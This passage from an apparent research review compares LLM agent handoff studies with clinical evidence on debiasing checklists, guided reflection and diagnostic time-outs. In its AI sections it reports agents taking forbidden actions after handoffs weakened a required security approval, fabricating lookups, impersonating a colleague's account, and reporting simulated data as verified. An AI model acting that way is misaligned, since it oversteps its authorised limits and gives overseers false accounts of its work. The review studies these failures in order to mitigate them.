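This result has limits. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 wrote no real reasoning in most of their overrides, so there was nothing to examine in those cases. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer. Gong and colleagues cannot tell whether receivers replace their own judgement with the sender's or consider both and give the sender's too much weight. Some questions were also ambiguous. When asked for the "spouse of the leading lady" in *Gone with the Wind*, the receiver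 switched from the actress's husband to her character's. In such cases the message may have changed how the receiver understood the question, which is a milder fault than ignoring a plain fact.

### Chains that drift back

The recall-vote chains of Hsu and colleagues seem to show the opposite, because receivers moved back towards their own judgement. The agents rated 32 cases on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from −1 (strongly oppose the recall) to +1 (strongly support it). Only the first agent saw ten social media comments, most of them in favour of recall.

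The comments shifted the first agent by 0.171, about half a step on the seven-point scale. The shift was 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third. The second agent kept 61% of the first agent's shift and the third kept 74% of the second's, so it is unclear whether a longer chain would remove the influence altogether. The shift also weakened in chains of three identical models, so the decline did not depend on mixing models from different companies.

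Hsu and colleagues then varied what each agent passed on and measured how far the later agents ended up from the position they took on the evidence alone.

| What the sender passed on | Average distance from the receiver's own position |
|---|---|
| Rating, confidence and written reason | 0.097 |
| Written reason only | 0.067 |
| Rating and confidence only | 0.021 |

The written reason accounted for most of the influence. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that a changed verdict did more damage when the argument changed with it. But a written reason can also state a verdict, so the comparison does not prove that arguments matter more than conclusions. The reasons also gave little sign of where the influence came from. Only 4.9% of those written by the first agent repeated a specific claim from the comments, and the agents that repeated nothing still shifted by 0.147. Someone checking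 the messages for suspicious claims would therefore have missed nearly all of the influence.

The two sets of results can both hold because an average can shrink while many individual receivers copy the sender. When the inherited rating differed from the receiver's own, receivers adopted it unchanged 53% of the time if it came from a different model and 76% of the time if it came from the same one. The average fell because the other receivers moved back, some only part of the way. Gong and colleagues counted answers one by one, so the answers that survived did not offset those that were lost. A rating can also fall between two views, but a factual answer usually cannot, since a receiver choosing between Kenya and Tanzania has to name one.

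Instructions may explain some of the difference. Hsu and colleagues told receivers that the previous judgement was "for reference only" and that they should form their own from the evidence. But Gong and colleagues tried a similar instruction, and it made no detectable difference. The type of task seems at least as important. The recall questions have no agreed right answer, so a receiver that returns to its own reading is more independent but not necessarily more accurate. If its own reading was poor, returning to it would lose the benefit of a good message.

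### What gets lost in the handoff

The sender in these experiments passed on a whole message, but agents often pass on a summary or a plan. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether firm requirements survive such handoffs. In one invented office task, an agent has to send a document to a supplier before a deadline, but sharing it outside the company requires a security approval that nobody has given. A reviewing agent spots the missing approval. The handoff then calls the approval "a formality" that should not hold up the deadline, and the next agent mentions that it is missing but asks to send the document anyway.

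The researchers ran 1,296 such episodes, and the reviewer had correctly identified the requirement in every one. They had models write the handoff in different ways, then recorded how often it no longer presented the requirement as binding and how often the next agent chose a forbidden action.

| How the handoff treated the requirement | Requirement weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it in full | 0% | 0% |
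| Summarised it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Left the missing approval to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Placed it inside an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Summarised it in a fixed format | 27.8% | 0% |

These rates do not show how often ordinary handoffs fail, because the researchers chose styles that were likely to weaken a requirement. They also told the next agent to trust the handoff and not to let mere caveats stop it. That instruction makes forbidden actions more likely, but it affects the first column less, since that column describes the handoff itself.

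Sun and colleagues tested repairs on 64 weakened handoffs, giving each to two versions of the next agent. Without repair, those agents chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. When the researchers restored the full requirement, with its stop label, the missing condition, the person responsible and a permitted alternative, the rate fell to zero. The stop label mattered most. In a related comparison, adding it alone reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing condition reduced them to 73.4%. Ward staff who read "CT abdomen pending" have a similar problem, because they know which result is missing but not what must wait for it.

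Telling the next agent to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%. But the handoff was still defective, so another agent that read it without that instruction could make the same mistake.

Doubt about a fact can disappear in the same way as a requirement. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two commercial memory tools, which store facts from conversations for an agent to use later. In all ten test cases, both tools turned a passing remark that "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" into a flat statement that Alice had administrator access. Kwon then gave five models different wordings of this false claim. With the flat statement, each model wrongly granted access on 81% of all requests. With "Alice is probably an admin", two Claude models never wrongly granted access, and the other three did so on 24% to 40% of requests.

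An "unverified" tag attached to a flat statement was much less reliable than a hedge in the sentence itself, and two of the models ignored the tag completely. Gong and colleagues' "unverified tool" label also failed. Hedged wording doesn't fully solve the problem, though, because most of the models treated "reportedly" much like a plain assertion. The three models tested with a second, accurate record to check against went back to making correct decisions. Kwon's tasks were small and artificial, but they come close to the full pattern of diagnostic momentum.

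A claim can gain details as well as certainty. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) passed claims through chains of five small models, each of which wrote a summary for the next. The available evidence could neither confirm nor refute these claims. In a chain of five different models, unsupported additions grew from 6% of the text after the first model to 59% after the last, and only 31% of the final versions still meant the same as the original. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it asked for a "verified summary" but gave the models nothing to verify the claim with.

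When Cao and Dou had each model pass on a record that labelled the claim as unsupported and listed its source and evidence, the additions almost stopped. In chains that used one model throughout, they made up 2% of the final text, compared with 31% without the record. The record also put the claim in its own field, which may have led the models to copy it instead of rewriting it. The experiment cannot separate that effect from any benefit of labelling the claim as unsupported.

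A confidence score is a shorter way to pass on doubt, but Shi and colleagues point out that it does not show the reason for the doubt. A sender may be unsure because its search found too little, in which case the receiver would need to search again, or because the request was ambiguous, in which case the receiver would need to ask a question.

### How long an error stays hidden

In a long task, many steps may pass before anyone sees the result of a false premise. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. Believing it had asked the right person, it then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

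Wang and colleagues traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The first consequential error came a median of 18% of the way through a run, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run later. In about a quarter of the runs, the original error was a fabrication, such as a reported lookup that no agent had performed. In ten others, a manager agent had given its team a garbled or different version of the task, so the agents never worked on the real question.

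In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Gong and colleagues found the same failure in single handoffs, but here it occurred over a longer task.

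An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the original error. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the same problem returned in another form. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and a restart would have repeated it.

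The sample makes correction look rarer than it is because it contains only failures. A run in which an agent found and removed an error early would probably have succeeded and stayed out of the study. An AI model did the annotation, and no human checked even a subset of it. In the runs that already had a human label, the model placed the start of the error within one step of that label 59% of the time. Where the two differed, the model usually placed the error earlier, often because the false assumption was already in the plan before an agent acted on it.

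*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of coding agents, found a similar delay. Human annotators labeled 1,794 runs by seven frontier models. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. Most started with a mistake about the facts of the situation. The paper concludes that developers should check agents' work early instead of judging only the final result.

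## Which forcing functions, checklists and reflection methods have worked for clinicians?

In controlled experiments, doctors diagnosed more accurately when they reviewed a case by a set procedure or had practised telling similar diseases apart. Teaching doctors about cognitive bias, or giving them checklists to help them watch for it, has mostly made no measurable difference. Nearly all the evidence comes from written cases, and few of the experiments involved a diagnosis inherited from a colleague.

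### Rules to remember and devices that block

A forcing function is a rule or device that makes a person do a check before going on. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) describes forcing functions that range from those that only encourage a desired response to those that make an error impossible. For example, if a hospital removes concentrated potassium from its wards, nobody there can give it by mistake.

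A cognitive forcing strategy is weaker than its name suggests, because the doctor has to learn a rule, notice when it applies and then follow it without any external enforcement. Croskerry's *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) divides these strategies into three levels.

| Level | Where it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Any decision | Knowing that fatigue and overload encourage shortcuts, and reviewing one's own thinking for that reason |
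| Generic | An error that can occur with many illnesses | Asking which diagnosis would be most dangerous to miss |
| Specific | One clinical situation | Ordering an ECG, a troponin test and a chest X-ray for every adult with chest pain whose condition is worsening |

The generic and specific examples come from The Rheumatologist's *Debiasing Strategies*. A hospital could automate the chest pain rule by having its software order the three tests. The universal strategy is much harder to automate, and a tired doctor may forget it.

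Croskerry and colleagues also list the strategy of keeping inherited diagnoses from doctors until they have formed their own opinions. Some emergency physicians don't read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient. In the veterans' hospitals that Ly and colleagues studied, such a physician would not have started with the words "heart failure" in mind. But the notes may contain facts that the physician needs early. Croskerry and colleagues also knew of no published examples of the strategy in use.

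### Teaching students to watch for bias

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues tested whether students can learn forcing strategies in a classroom (*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, 2014). The participants were final-year medical students on a four-week emergency medicine rotation at McMaster University in Canada. A 90-minute seminar on two biases was attended by 145 students, while 46 others had that time for private study. The biases were search satisficing, in which a doctor finds one problem, such as a broken bone in the hand, and stops looking for others, and availability bias, in which a doctor chooses a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. In the seminar, students practised countering both biases on example cases and received feedback.

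More than three weeks later, their final examination included six test cases, each with an X-ray or an ECG.

| Test cases | What the researchers counted | Seminar | No seminar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two problems present | Students who looked for a second diagnosis | 52% | 48% |
| One problem present | Students who named a second diagnosis that did not exist | 64% | 77% |
| An uncommon illness resembling a common one | Students who named the uncommon illness | 45% | 45% |

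None of the differences was statistically significant. Students in both groups were at least as likely to report a second problem when there was none as when there was one. They could not tell a real second problem from an imaginary one, so encouraging them to search more would have done little good.

The trial could have missed a modest benefit because it was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points or more. The researchers did not assign students at random. The first eight groups to take the course received the seminar and the next three did not. A curriculum change then ended recruitment early. The effect of a single seminar may also fade within three weeks, although the same team found no effect in a smaller pilot even when they tested students immediately.

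Other attempts to teach clinicians about bias have had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals learned about errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children and then made fewer mistakes on written cases. The training focused on one condition, so it may have taught participants about the condition as well as about bias. A workshop for family medicine residents did not make them better at recognising when they were at risk of bias. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites an experiment by Chew and colleagues in which final-year students who had learned about bias did better than a control group on five cases designed to trigger it.

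### Checklists

An on-screen checklist does not depend on the doctor's memory, and software can block progress until the doctor completes it. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested one such checklist called SLOW, which stands for "Sure?", "Look/Lacking/Link", "Opposite" and "Worst case scenario". Volunteers, from medical students to senior doctors, worked through ten online cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias. The software randomly assigned half of them to use SLOW, which they had to complete after each case before moving on. An on-screen timer counted upwards to create a sense of urgency.

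Participants solved an average of 2.8 cases with the checklist and 3.1 without it. The uncertainty range for the difference runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases with the checklist to 0.45 more. In the case that specifically tested diagnostic momentum, 4 of 37 people solved it with the checklist and 3 of 37 without. In another case, which combined momentum with the framing effect, 11 solved it with the checklist and 15 without.

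SLOW barely slowed participants down. Those who used it took about 25 minutes over the ten cases and the others took about 23, a difference of roughly 11 seconds per case that could easily be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants simply clicked through the list. Participants could fill in the boxes, as the software required, without reconsidering the case.

The trial has serious weaknesses. About 300 people took part, but three quarters gave up early or gave unusable answers, and the paper gives the number left as 74, 76 and 78 in different places. Some cases may also have been too hard for a prompt to help, since 67 of 74 participants failed the momentum case and 73 failed one about how common a disease is. Still, the uncertainty range excludes an improvement of one case in ten, which is roughly what the researchers had hoped for.

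In separate interviews, participants thought aloud while using SLOW. They liked it, and some produced safer treatment plans even when their diagnosis did not improve. O'Sullivan and Schofield point out that thinking aloud may itself make people more deliberate, which could explain why the interviews were more encouraging than the trial.

Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues found that neither a checklist about bias nor a checklist of specific things to look for significantly reduced errors in interpreting ECGs. In their study, *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, 61 residents and cardiology trainees interpreted 20 ECGs and then checked their work. One group checked for signs of bias in their own thinking, another went through the features of the ECG (such as rate and rhythm), and a control group was told only to check carefully.

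Some of these ECGs came with a misleading diagnosis, so this is one of the few trials to test something like an inherited label. For example, a note might read "rule out atrial fibrillation", an irregular heart rhythm, when the patient had only some early beats. Participants made an average of 1.08 errors on the ECGs with a misleading diagnosis and 0.67 on those not designed to mislead, though the two sets of ECGs may also have differed in difficulty. The bias checklist did not help with the ECGs that had a misleading diagnosis.

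Participants changed only 97 of 1,220 interpretations (8%), and the changed versions averaged 1.86 errors, compared with 1.87 before. A check after the diagnosis can help only if the person finds a reason to change the diagnosis and then changes it correctly.

Checklists of facts have had some success elsewhere. In an earlier study by Sibbald's group, participants used the same list of ECG features on more complex ECGs and corrected a significant number of errors. Sibbald and colleagues also describe an experiment by Shimizu in which a list of possible diagnoses reduced medical students' errors but a bias checklist did not, though the differences were small and inconsistent. The review *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* found improvements in two Canadian cardiology studies but none from a checklist of symptoms. Whether such lists help probably depends on the difficulty of the case and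 whether they contain something the doctor would otherwise have missed.

### Guided reflection

In guided reflection, the doctor gives a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it and the findings that should be present but are not. The doctor makes the same three lists for each alternative and then decides which diagnosis is most likely. Unlike the boxes in SLOW, these lists are hard to fill in without rereading the case.

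In guided reflection, doctors list the expected findings that are missing, which may be especially useful when an inherited diagnosis is wrong. Residents in Sibbald and Cavalcanti's experiment almost never found the right diagnosis when the only clue was that expected signs were absent.

In 2010, Sílvia Mamede and colleagues in Rotterdam tested whether reflection counteracts availability bias. They first had 36 residents judge how well a stated diagnosis fitted each of six cases. The residents then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which looked like earlier ones but had different causes. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alikes and 2.19 on the others, which suggests that the earlier cases had misled them. First-year residents did not score lower on the look-alikes.

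All the residents then diagnosed the look-alikes again using guided reflection. The second-year residents' score rose from 1.55 to 2.03, which recovered about three quarters of the gap. The first-year residents improved from 2.03 to 2.31, although the earlier cases had not misled them. Reflection therefore seems to improve diagnosis generally, not only by removing a bias. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the cases a second time, since no group diagnosed them again without guided reflection.

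Reflection doesn't always work. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* describes a study by Li and colleagues in which reflection did not always correct residents who had mistaken other illnesses for dengue fever, or dengue fever for other illnesses. Hartigan and colleagues report that medical students who reflected on their initial diagnoses and revised them gained very little. In another of Mamede's experiments, conscious deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases but students less accurate. Hartigan and colleagues suggest that reflection works only for people with enough background knowledge.

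Reflection also has to be applied to the right cases. Sibbald and colleagues cite evidence that it is ineffective when doctors choose which cases to review. A doctor who has accepted a wrong diagnosis often feels no less confident, as the eye-tracking experiment found, so a doctor who reflects only when in doubt will miss many of the cases where reflection is most needed. Reflecting on every patient would avoid this problem but take a lot of time.

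### Practising the differences between diseases

A doctor who knows what separates two similar diseases may be harder to mislead about either of them. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, tested this with 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian hospitals. The experiment had three stages:

1. Each resident spent up to two hours on written cases, either of diseases that cause jaundice or of diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. They compared the possible diagnoses by guided reflection and listed the findings that told them apart. They then checked their lists against those of four experts.
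2. A week later, in what seemed to be a separate study, each resident judged a set of diagnosed cases. The set included one case of either viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea.
3. The residents then diagnosed six new cases without any special instructions. Three resembled hepatitis and three resembled inflammatory bowel disease, but all had other causes.

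A resident who had just seen hepatitis would tend to diagnose it again in the jaundice cases. The researchers expected residents who had practised on jaundice to resist this tendency. The table gives average accuracy from 0 to 1, regrouped by whether residents had practised on the type of case they were diagnosing.

| | Had not practised on this type | Had practised on this type |
|---|---|---|
| Had not just seen a similar disease | 0.36 | 0.41 |
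| Had just seen a similar disease | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Practice raised accuracy by 0.16 when residents had just seen a look-alike, with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.27. Without a look-alike, the gain was 0.05, which could be due to chance. Practice also halved how often residents gave the misleading diagnosis, from an average of 0.60 times to 0.30 across the three cases.

The benefit must have come largely from what the residents learned about particular diseases. All of them had practised the same reflection procedure, on one set of diseases or the other. If the procedure had simply made them more careful thinkers, it should have protected them equally on both sets.

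The protection was incomplete. Even with practice, residents scored only 0.40 on cases the researchers had chosen to be difficult. Mamede and colleagues tested them after one week and expect that doctors would need repeated sessions to keep the benefit. The protection was also narrow, so a hospital would need separate exercises for each group of similar diseases.

Two other experiments tested what participants already knew instead of teaching them. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, 62 Dutch residents diagnosed cases after seeing others that looked similar, then took a rapid test on which findings belonged to which disease. Those who knew more of the distinguishing features gave the misleading diagnosis an average of 0.35 times in four cases, compared with 0.97 times for those who knew fewer.

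The other experiment concerned anchoring. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* describes earlier work showing that a striking but irrelevant detail can lower residents' accuracy. In 2024, Mamede's group tested residents' knowledge of distinguishing features and, a week later, gave them cases with and without such a detail early on. Residents with more knowledge were misled by the detail less often, although they spent no longer on those cases than residents with less. All the residents worked more slowly and felt less confident when the detail was present, so taking extra time was not enough to protect them.

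These two experiments did not randomly assign residents' level of knowledge, so the more knowledgeable residents may also have been better diagnosticians in other ways. The Brazilian trial is stronger evidence because it randomly assigned what participants practised on.

### The size of the average gain

*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal and colleagues, 2022) combined 29 studies, with 2,732 participants, of tools meant for use while diagnosing. The results varied widely, and about 70% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance. That share fell to 38% when the researchers removed three studies that had trained people with the tool before measuring its effect. The remaining studies gave an average effect (Hedges' g) of 0.20, with an uncertainty range of 0.10 to 0.29.

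Hedges' g expresses a gain relative to how much people's scores normally vary. Apart from a small correction, it is

g = (average score with the tool − average score without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average. If it is 20 percentage points, a g of 0.20 means a gain of 4 points, with an uncertainty range of 2 to about 6. A doctor who would have got 50 of 100 cases right would get 54 right with a tool. The average doctor with a tool would score higher than about 58% of doctors without one.

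Staal and colleagues call this effect small but clinically important, which is reasonable for a cheap tool used on many patients. However, it is far too small to undo the 30-point fall in accuracy among the physicians in Meyer and colleagues' simulator.

A single trial could also easily miss a gain of this size. A rough calculation from the SLOW results gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 cases, so a g of 0.20 would mean 0.3 more correct cases out of ten, which is within the trial's uncertainty range. SLOW's failure is therefore evidence against a large benefit but not against a typical one.

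Guided reflection seems to do somewhat better than the average tool. A review by Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth covered 44 studies with 4,380 medical professionals and found an effect of 0.38 for reflection (range 0.23 to 0.52). With the same standard deviation of 20 points, that would mean a gain of nearly 8 points. The two averages come from different selections of studies, so reflection may not explain the whole gap between them.

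Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion from 28 studies. Guided reflection was the most consistently successful method, supported by five of the studies. They also report that cognitive forcing strategies improved accuracy, but Prakash and colleagues consider the effectiveness of everything except reflection and a few related teaching methods unknown, because the studies had too many methodological problems. Lambe and colleagues warn that most participants were early in their careers, so neither review provides much evidence about senior doctors.

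Mamede and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to when doctors receive the help. In their reading of the research, instructions and tools used during a diagnosis can reduce errors, but lessons about reasoning and bias given beforehand had not reduced them. Their own training worked even though doctors received it a week earlier, and they credit its focus on particular diseases.

### Biased thinking or missing knowledge

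Researchers disagree about which remedies to pursue partly because they disagree about why doctors make mistakes. One view is that doctors usually know enough but think in biased ways, trusting a quick but mistaken intuition without checking it. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, tells new residents that errors come largely from faulty thinking, not lack of knowledge. On this view, doctors who learn to recognise biases and slow down should make fewer errors with any disease.

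The other view is that diagnostic errors come from missing knowledge, especially the kind gained by seeing many patients. In *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024) argue that fast judgements are no less reliable than slow ones and that both depend on what the doctor has learned. They advise emergency teachers not to teach general reasoning or debiasing strategies. They favour practice that mixes examples of different diseases, so students learn to tell them apart. In an experiment by Hatala and colleagues, students who learned to read ECGs this way were about 50% more accurate on a new test.

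Investigations of real mistakes seem to support the first view. Mamede and colleagues cite studies of malpractice claims and patient files that found reasoning errors in about 75% of cases. But investigators usually know how the case ended. Zwaan and colleagues asked physicians from a society devoted to improving diagnosis to look for biases in written cases. The physicians agreed on which biases were present no more often than expected by chance, and they found twice as many when the last sentence of a case revealed that the diagnosis was wrong.

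The trials give little support to the prediction that general awareness of bias will reduce errors. The McMaster seminar, SLOW and the bias checklist for ECGs all failed to show a benefit. Hartigan and colleagues add an experiment by Norman in which residents told to slow down took longer but were no more accurate. The studies by Jenkins and Chew are exceptions, so the idea is not dead, and *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* counts pessimism about correcting bias among the reasons why medicine has neglected the subject. (Pelaccia and colleagues overstate their case slightly when they describe the McMaster trial as randomised.)

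A stricter test in Brazil supported the knowledge view, since practice protected residents only on the diseases they had practised. But that view cannot explain why they needed protection. Residents without practice did worse on jaundice cases after seeing one case of hepatitis, even though seeing it did not remove anything they knew about jaundice. Bias caused these errors and specific knowledge made them less likely, as Mamede and colleagues accept.

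Guided reflection also does not fit neatly into either view. It gives doctors no new facts, so any improvement must come from knowledge they already had but had not used. Wagner's experiment suggested that language models can similarly fail to use knowledge they have.

Inherited diagnoses are a difficult case for the knowledge view. The students in Meyer and colleagues' simulator could recognise a heart attack when nobody suggested a diagnosis, but general knowledge did not protect them from a wrong suggestion. They may still have lacked specific knowledge of how a heart attack differs from a lung clot, which would also explain why the physicians did better. But many students never asked the questions that would have exposed the error, whereas the written cases in the reflection and practice experiments supplied every finding. Guided reflection might have prompted the students to ask, because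 it requires clinicians to list what is missing. Neither Mamede's reflection experiment nor the Brazilian trial tested that, or used a wrong diagnosis from a colleague.

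## Do diagnostic time-outs and structured handovers work on real wards?

A diagnostic time-out is a planned pause in which clinicians review the working diagnosis, the evidence against it, and the alternatives. On real wards, time-outs often lead clinicians to order new tests or change their plans, but the studies that counted diagnostic errors found no clear reduction. Structured handovers have better evidence. After residents on children's wards at nine hospitals adopted a standard format, diagnostic errors fell by about a third, even though the format does not include how certain a diagnosis is.

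### A five-minute time-out, step by step

The Hospitalist's *PHM 2024 Session Recap* describes a time-out for children in hospital that takes about five minutes:

1. A team member calls the time-out. The diagnosis may be unclear, the symptoms or test results may not fit it, or someone may have a "gut feeling" that something is off. Nurses also discuss each patient's progress in regular updates with the charge nurse, and a concern they raise there can trigger a time-out.
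2. The team gathers. It includes a senior doctor, the residents and the bedside nurse, and sometimes a respiratory therapist or the charge nurse.
3. They state the concern and go through the data, including vital signs, laboratory results and the scan images themselves. They also ask which measurements are missing and whether any treatment could be hiding a symptom.
4. They name the leading diagnosis and list the evidence for and against it. They then ask which dangerous diagnoses they cannot afford to miss, and whether a different organ system could be causing the symptoms.
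5. They agree on the next steps, such as taking a new history, examining the patient again, ordering tests, checking vital signs more often or asking a specialist.

The team writes down the concern, the data, its reasoning and the plan in separate sections of a template in the electronic record. The next team can then see the reasons for the diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself.

The presenters advise against a time-out when a patient is deteriorating fast, because the team should concentrate on treatment. They also keep the family out of the discussion so that staff can talk openly about frightening possibilities, and update the family afterwards. The Child Health Patient Safety Organization's *Team Diagnostic Timeout Template*, by contrast, lists the patient and family as team members. The headache case supports including them, since it was the patient's family who said she was not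 herself. The template also lists transfers between hospitals or units as a trigger, so the team pauses when a diagnosis is passed to new staff.

The Hospitalist describes two diagnostic time-outs. In one, a child's heartbeat had become unusually fast, and the time-out led to extra fluids and closer monitoring without delaying discharge. In the other, a patient with a viral lung infection was not recovering as expected. The time-out led to a new history and examination, which revealed botulism, and the patient did well after prompt treatment. The presenters chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often a time-out finds a missed disease.

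### What happened to error rates

The University of Iowa's *Diagnostic Time-Out* was a small randomised trial in which 14 physicians saw 100 adults with acute problems in an emergency department or a same-day clinic. Seven physicians worked as usual. The other seven examined each patient, gave a diagnosis and then read aloud a card that listed possible causes of the patient's main symptom. The cards listed 22 diagnoses on average and marked those that doctors often miss and those that are dangerous to miss. Reading one took 80 seconds on average.

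A month later, the researchers checked the diagnoses using medical records and telephone calls. The average error rate was 11.2% among physicians with the cards and 17.8% among those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the true effect of the cards between 12 percentage points more errors and 25 fewer. The researchers estimated that they would have needed 230 patients in each group to reliably detect a fall in the error rate from 20% to 10%.

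The cards themselves probably explain little of the difference. After reading them, physicians had an average of 6.5 diagnoses in mind instead of 4.3, but only one of the 53 patients in this group got a corrected diagnosis, which lowers the error rate by about two percentage points. In that case, the physician realised that medicines, not kidney failure, had caused the patient's swollen legs. No physician switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. Physicians who knew they would have to read the card may also have thought harder beforehand. The cards were a limited kind of time-out because they suggested alternatives without prompting physicians to look for evidence against the current diagnosis.

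Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Reboot*, tried a pocket card that guided doctors through a more analytical review. They asked senior residents at an Illinois hospital to use it for any patient whose diagnosis was still uncertain after 24 hours. Residents identified 25 such patients in three months without the card, but only seven in three months with it. The leading diagnosis changed for six of the seven patients with the card and 13 of the 25 without it. After adjustment for age and sex, the rates were 58.7% with the card and 53.1% without it, which was not a significant difference.

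Walayat and colleagues recorded whether the diagnosis changed but not whether the final one was right. Most of the changes in the card group made the diagnosis more specific, for example from "pneumonia" to "aspiration pneumonia". The clearest reversal was from a suspected mini-stroke to fainting with a psychological cause. The most informative result may be how rarely residents used the card. Each review took about 20 minutes, and residents most often said they had thought of doing one but lacked the time.

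In a pilot study at the University of Michigan, hospital doctors also used a diagnostic checklist on only 17 of 44 admitting shifts. Researchers offered it along with other aids, such as privacy screens, noise-cancelling headphones and breathing exercises. Some doctors found the checklist too basic or said it came too late in their reasoning. Compared with an earlier period, doctors' confidence and the number of diagnoses they recorded barely changed, but they ordered more laboratory tests, an average of 6.1 per patient instead of 4.7. The study could not measure diagnostic errors, so it is unclear whether the extra tests were useful.

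Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston tried to make time-outs easier to use. *Developing, pilot testing, and refining requirements for 3 EHR-integrated interventions* (Garber, Garabedian and colleagues, 2023) describes a five-step card that took clinicians two to three minutes per simulated case. The card asks them to name the working diagnosis, identify what does and doesn't fit it, discuss alternatives, look for gaps in the investigation, and share their uncertainty with the patient and note it in the record. In the hospital's software, clinicians could open the card from a dashboard that flagged patients at risk of a diagnostic error.

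In the third part of the programme, patients answered a questionnaire about what their diagnosis was and whether they thought it was correct. In an early test with 39 patients, only 18 named a diagnosis that matched the one in their record. Some of the others may have misunderstood their doctors, but a mismatch gives the team a reason to talk to the patient again.

In *An EHR-Integrated Intervention to Prevent Diagnostic Errors in Acute Care*, Garber, Lam and colleagues compared error rates before and after the hospital introduced all three parts. Two trained hospital doctors independently reviewed each of 675 cases, and a panel of experts settled disagreements. The estimated share of patients with a diagnostic error fell from 20.9% to 16.5%. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.84 (below 1 means lower odds of an error), with an uncertainty range of 0.48 to 1.47. Applied to the original 20.9%, that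 range is compatible with an error rate between 11% and 28%.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The pandemic changed both the patients and the hospital's work between the first period, which ended in March 2020, and the second, which began in January 2021. The reviewers had also taken part in the programme, which could have affected their judgements. One analysis found fewer harmful errors among high-risk patients, but the researchers had not planned it in advance, so it needs confirmation. Even a clear improvement would not have shown whether the time-out, the risk flags or the questionnaire was responsible.

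Other studies measured what clinicians did or how they felt. *A pause in pediatrics* (Yale, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) followed eight clinicians who used time-outs for a year. Every time-out led to new action, and more than half did not confirm the initial diagnosis. In *Leveraging diagnostic timeouts to foster interprofessional communication* (Bowen, Demeritt and colleagues, 2025), nurses on a 48-bed children's ward were taught to start time-outs. They started 13 in six months. Six led to further investigation and two to more intensive care. *iDISCERN* (Webber, Motta-Calderon and Fausone), a study of a digital time-out, found that residents became more comfortable with uncertainty. *A diagnostic time-out to improve differential diagnosis in pediatric abdominal pain* (Kasick, Melvin and Perera, 2021) found marginally better differential diagnoses in patients' records. These results show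 that time-outs are workable and can prompt fresh thinking, but some patients would probably have had new tests anyway as their illness developed.

### Choosing patients for a time-out

Like guided reflection, a time-out will miss errors the doctor feels sure about if it depends on the doctor's own doubts. Yet the residents in the Illinois study used the card only for uncertain diagnoses, and the clinicians in Yale and colleagues' study most often chose cases by intuition. A senior doctor told Garber and colleagues that, unless something prompts a doctor to rethink a diagnosis, doing so becomes harder after a few days with the same patient.

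The Brigham software tried to solve this problem by calculating risk from the record:

risk score = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₙXₙ

Each X is a risk factor, and each a is its weight. The first version weighted all factors equally. A score below 2 produced a green flag, a score from 2 to 5 a yellow flag with advice to consider a time-out, and a higher score a red flag with advice to take one. None of the factors depended on how confident the current doctor was. They included dementia, a language barrier, a recent emergency visit, transfer from another hospital, three or more specialist consultations and frequent changes of senior doctor.

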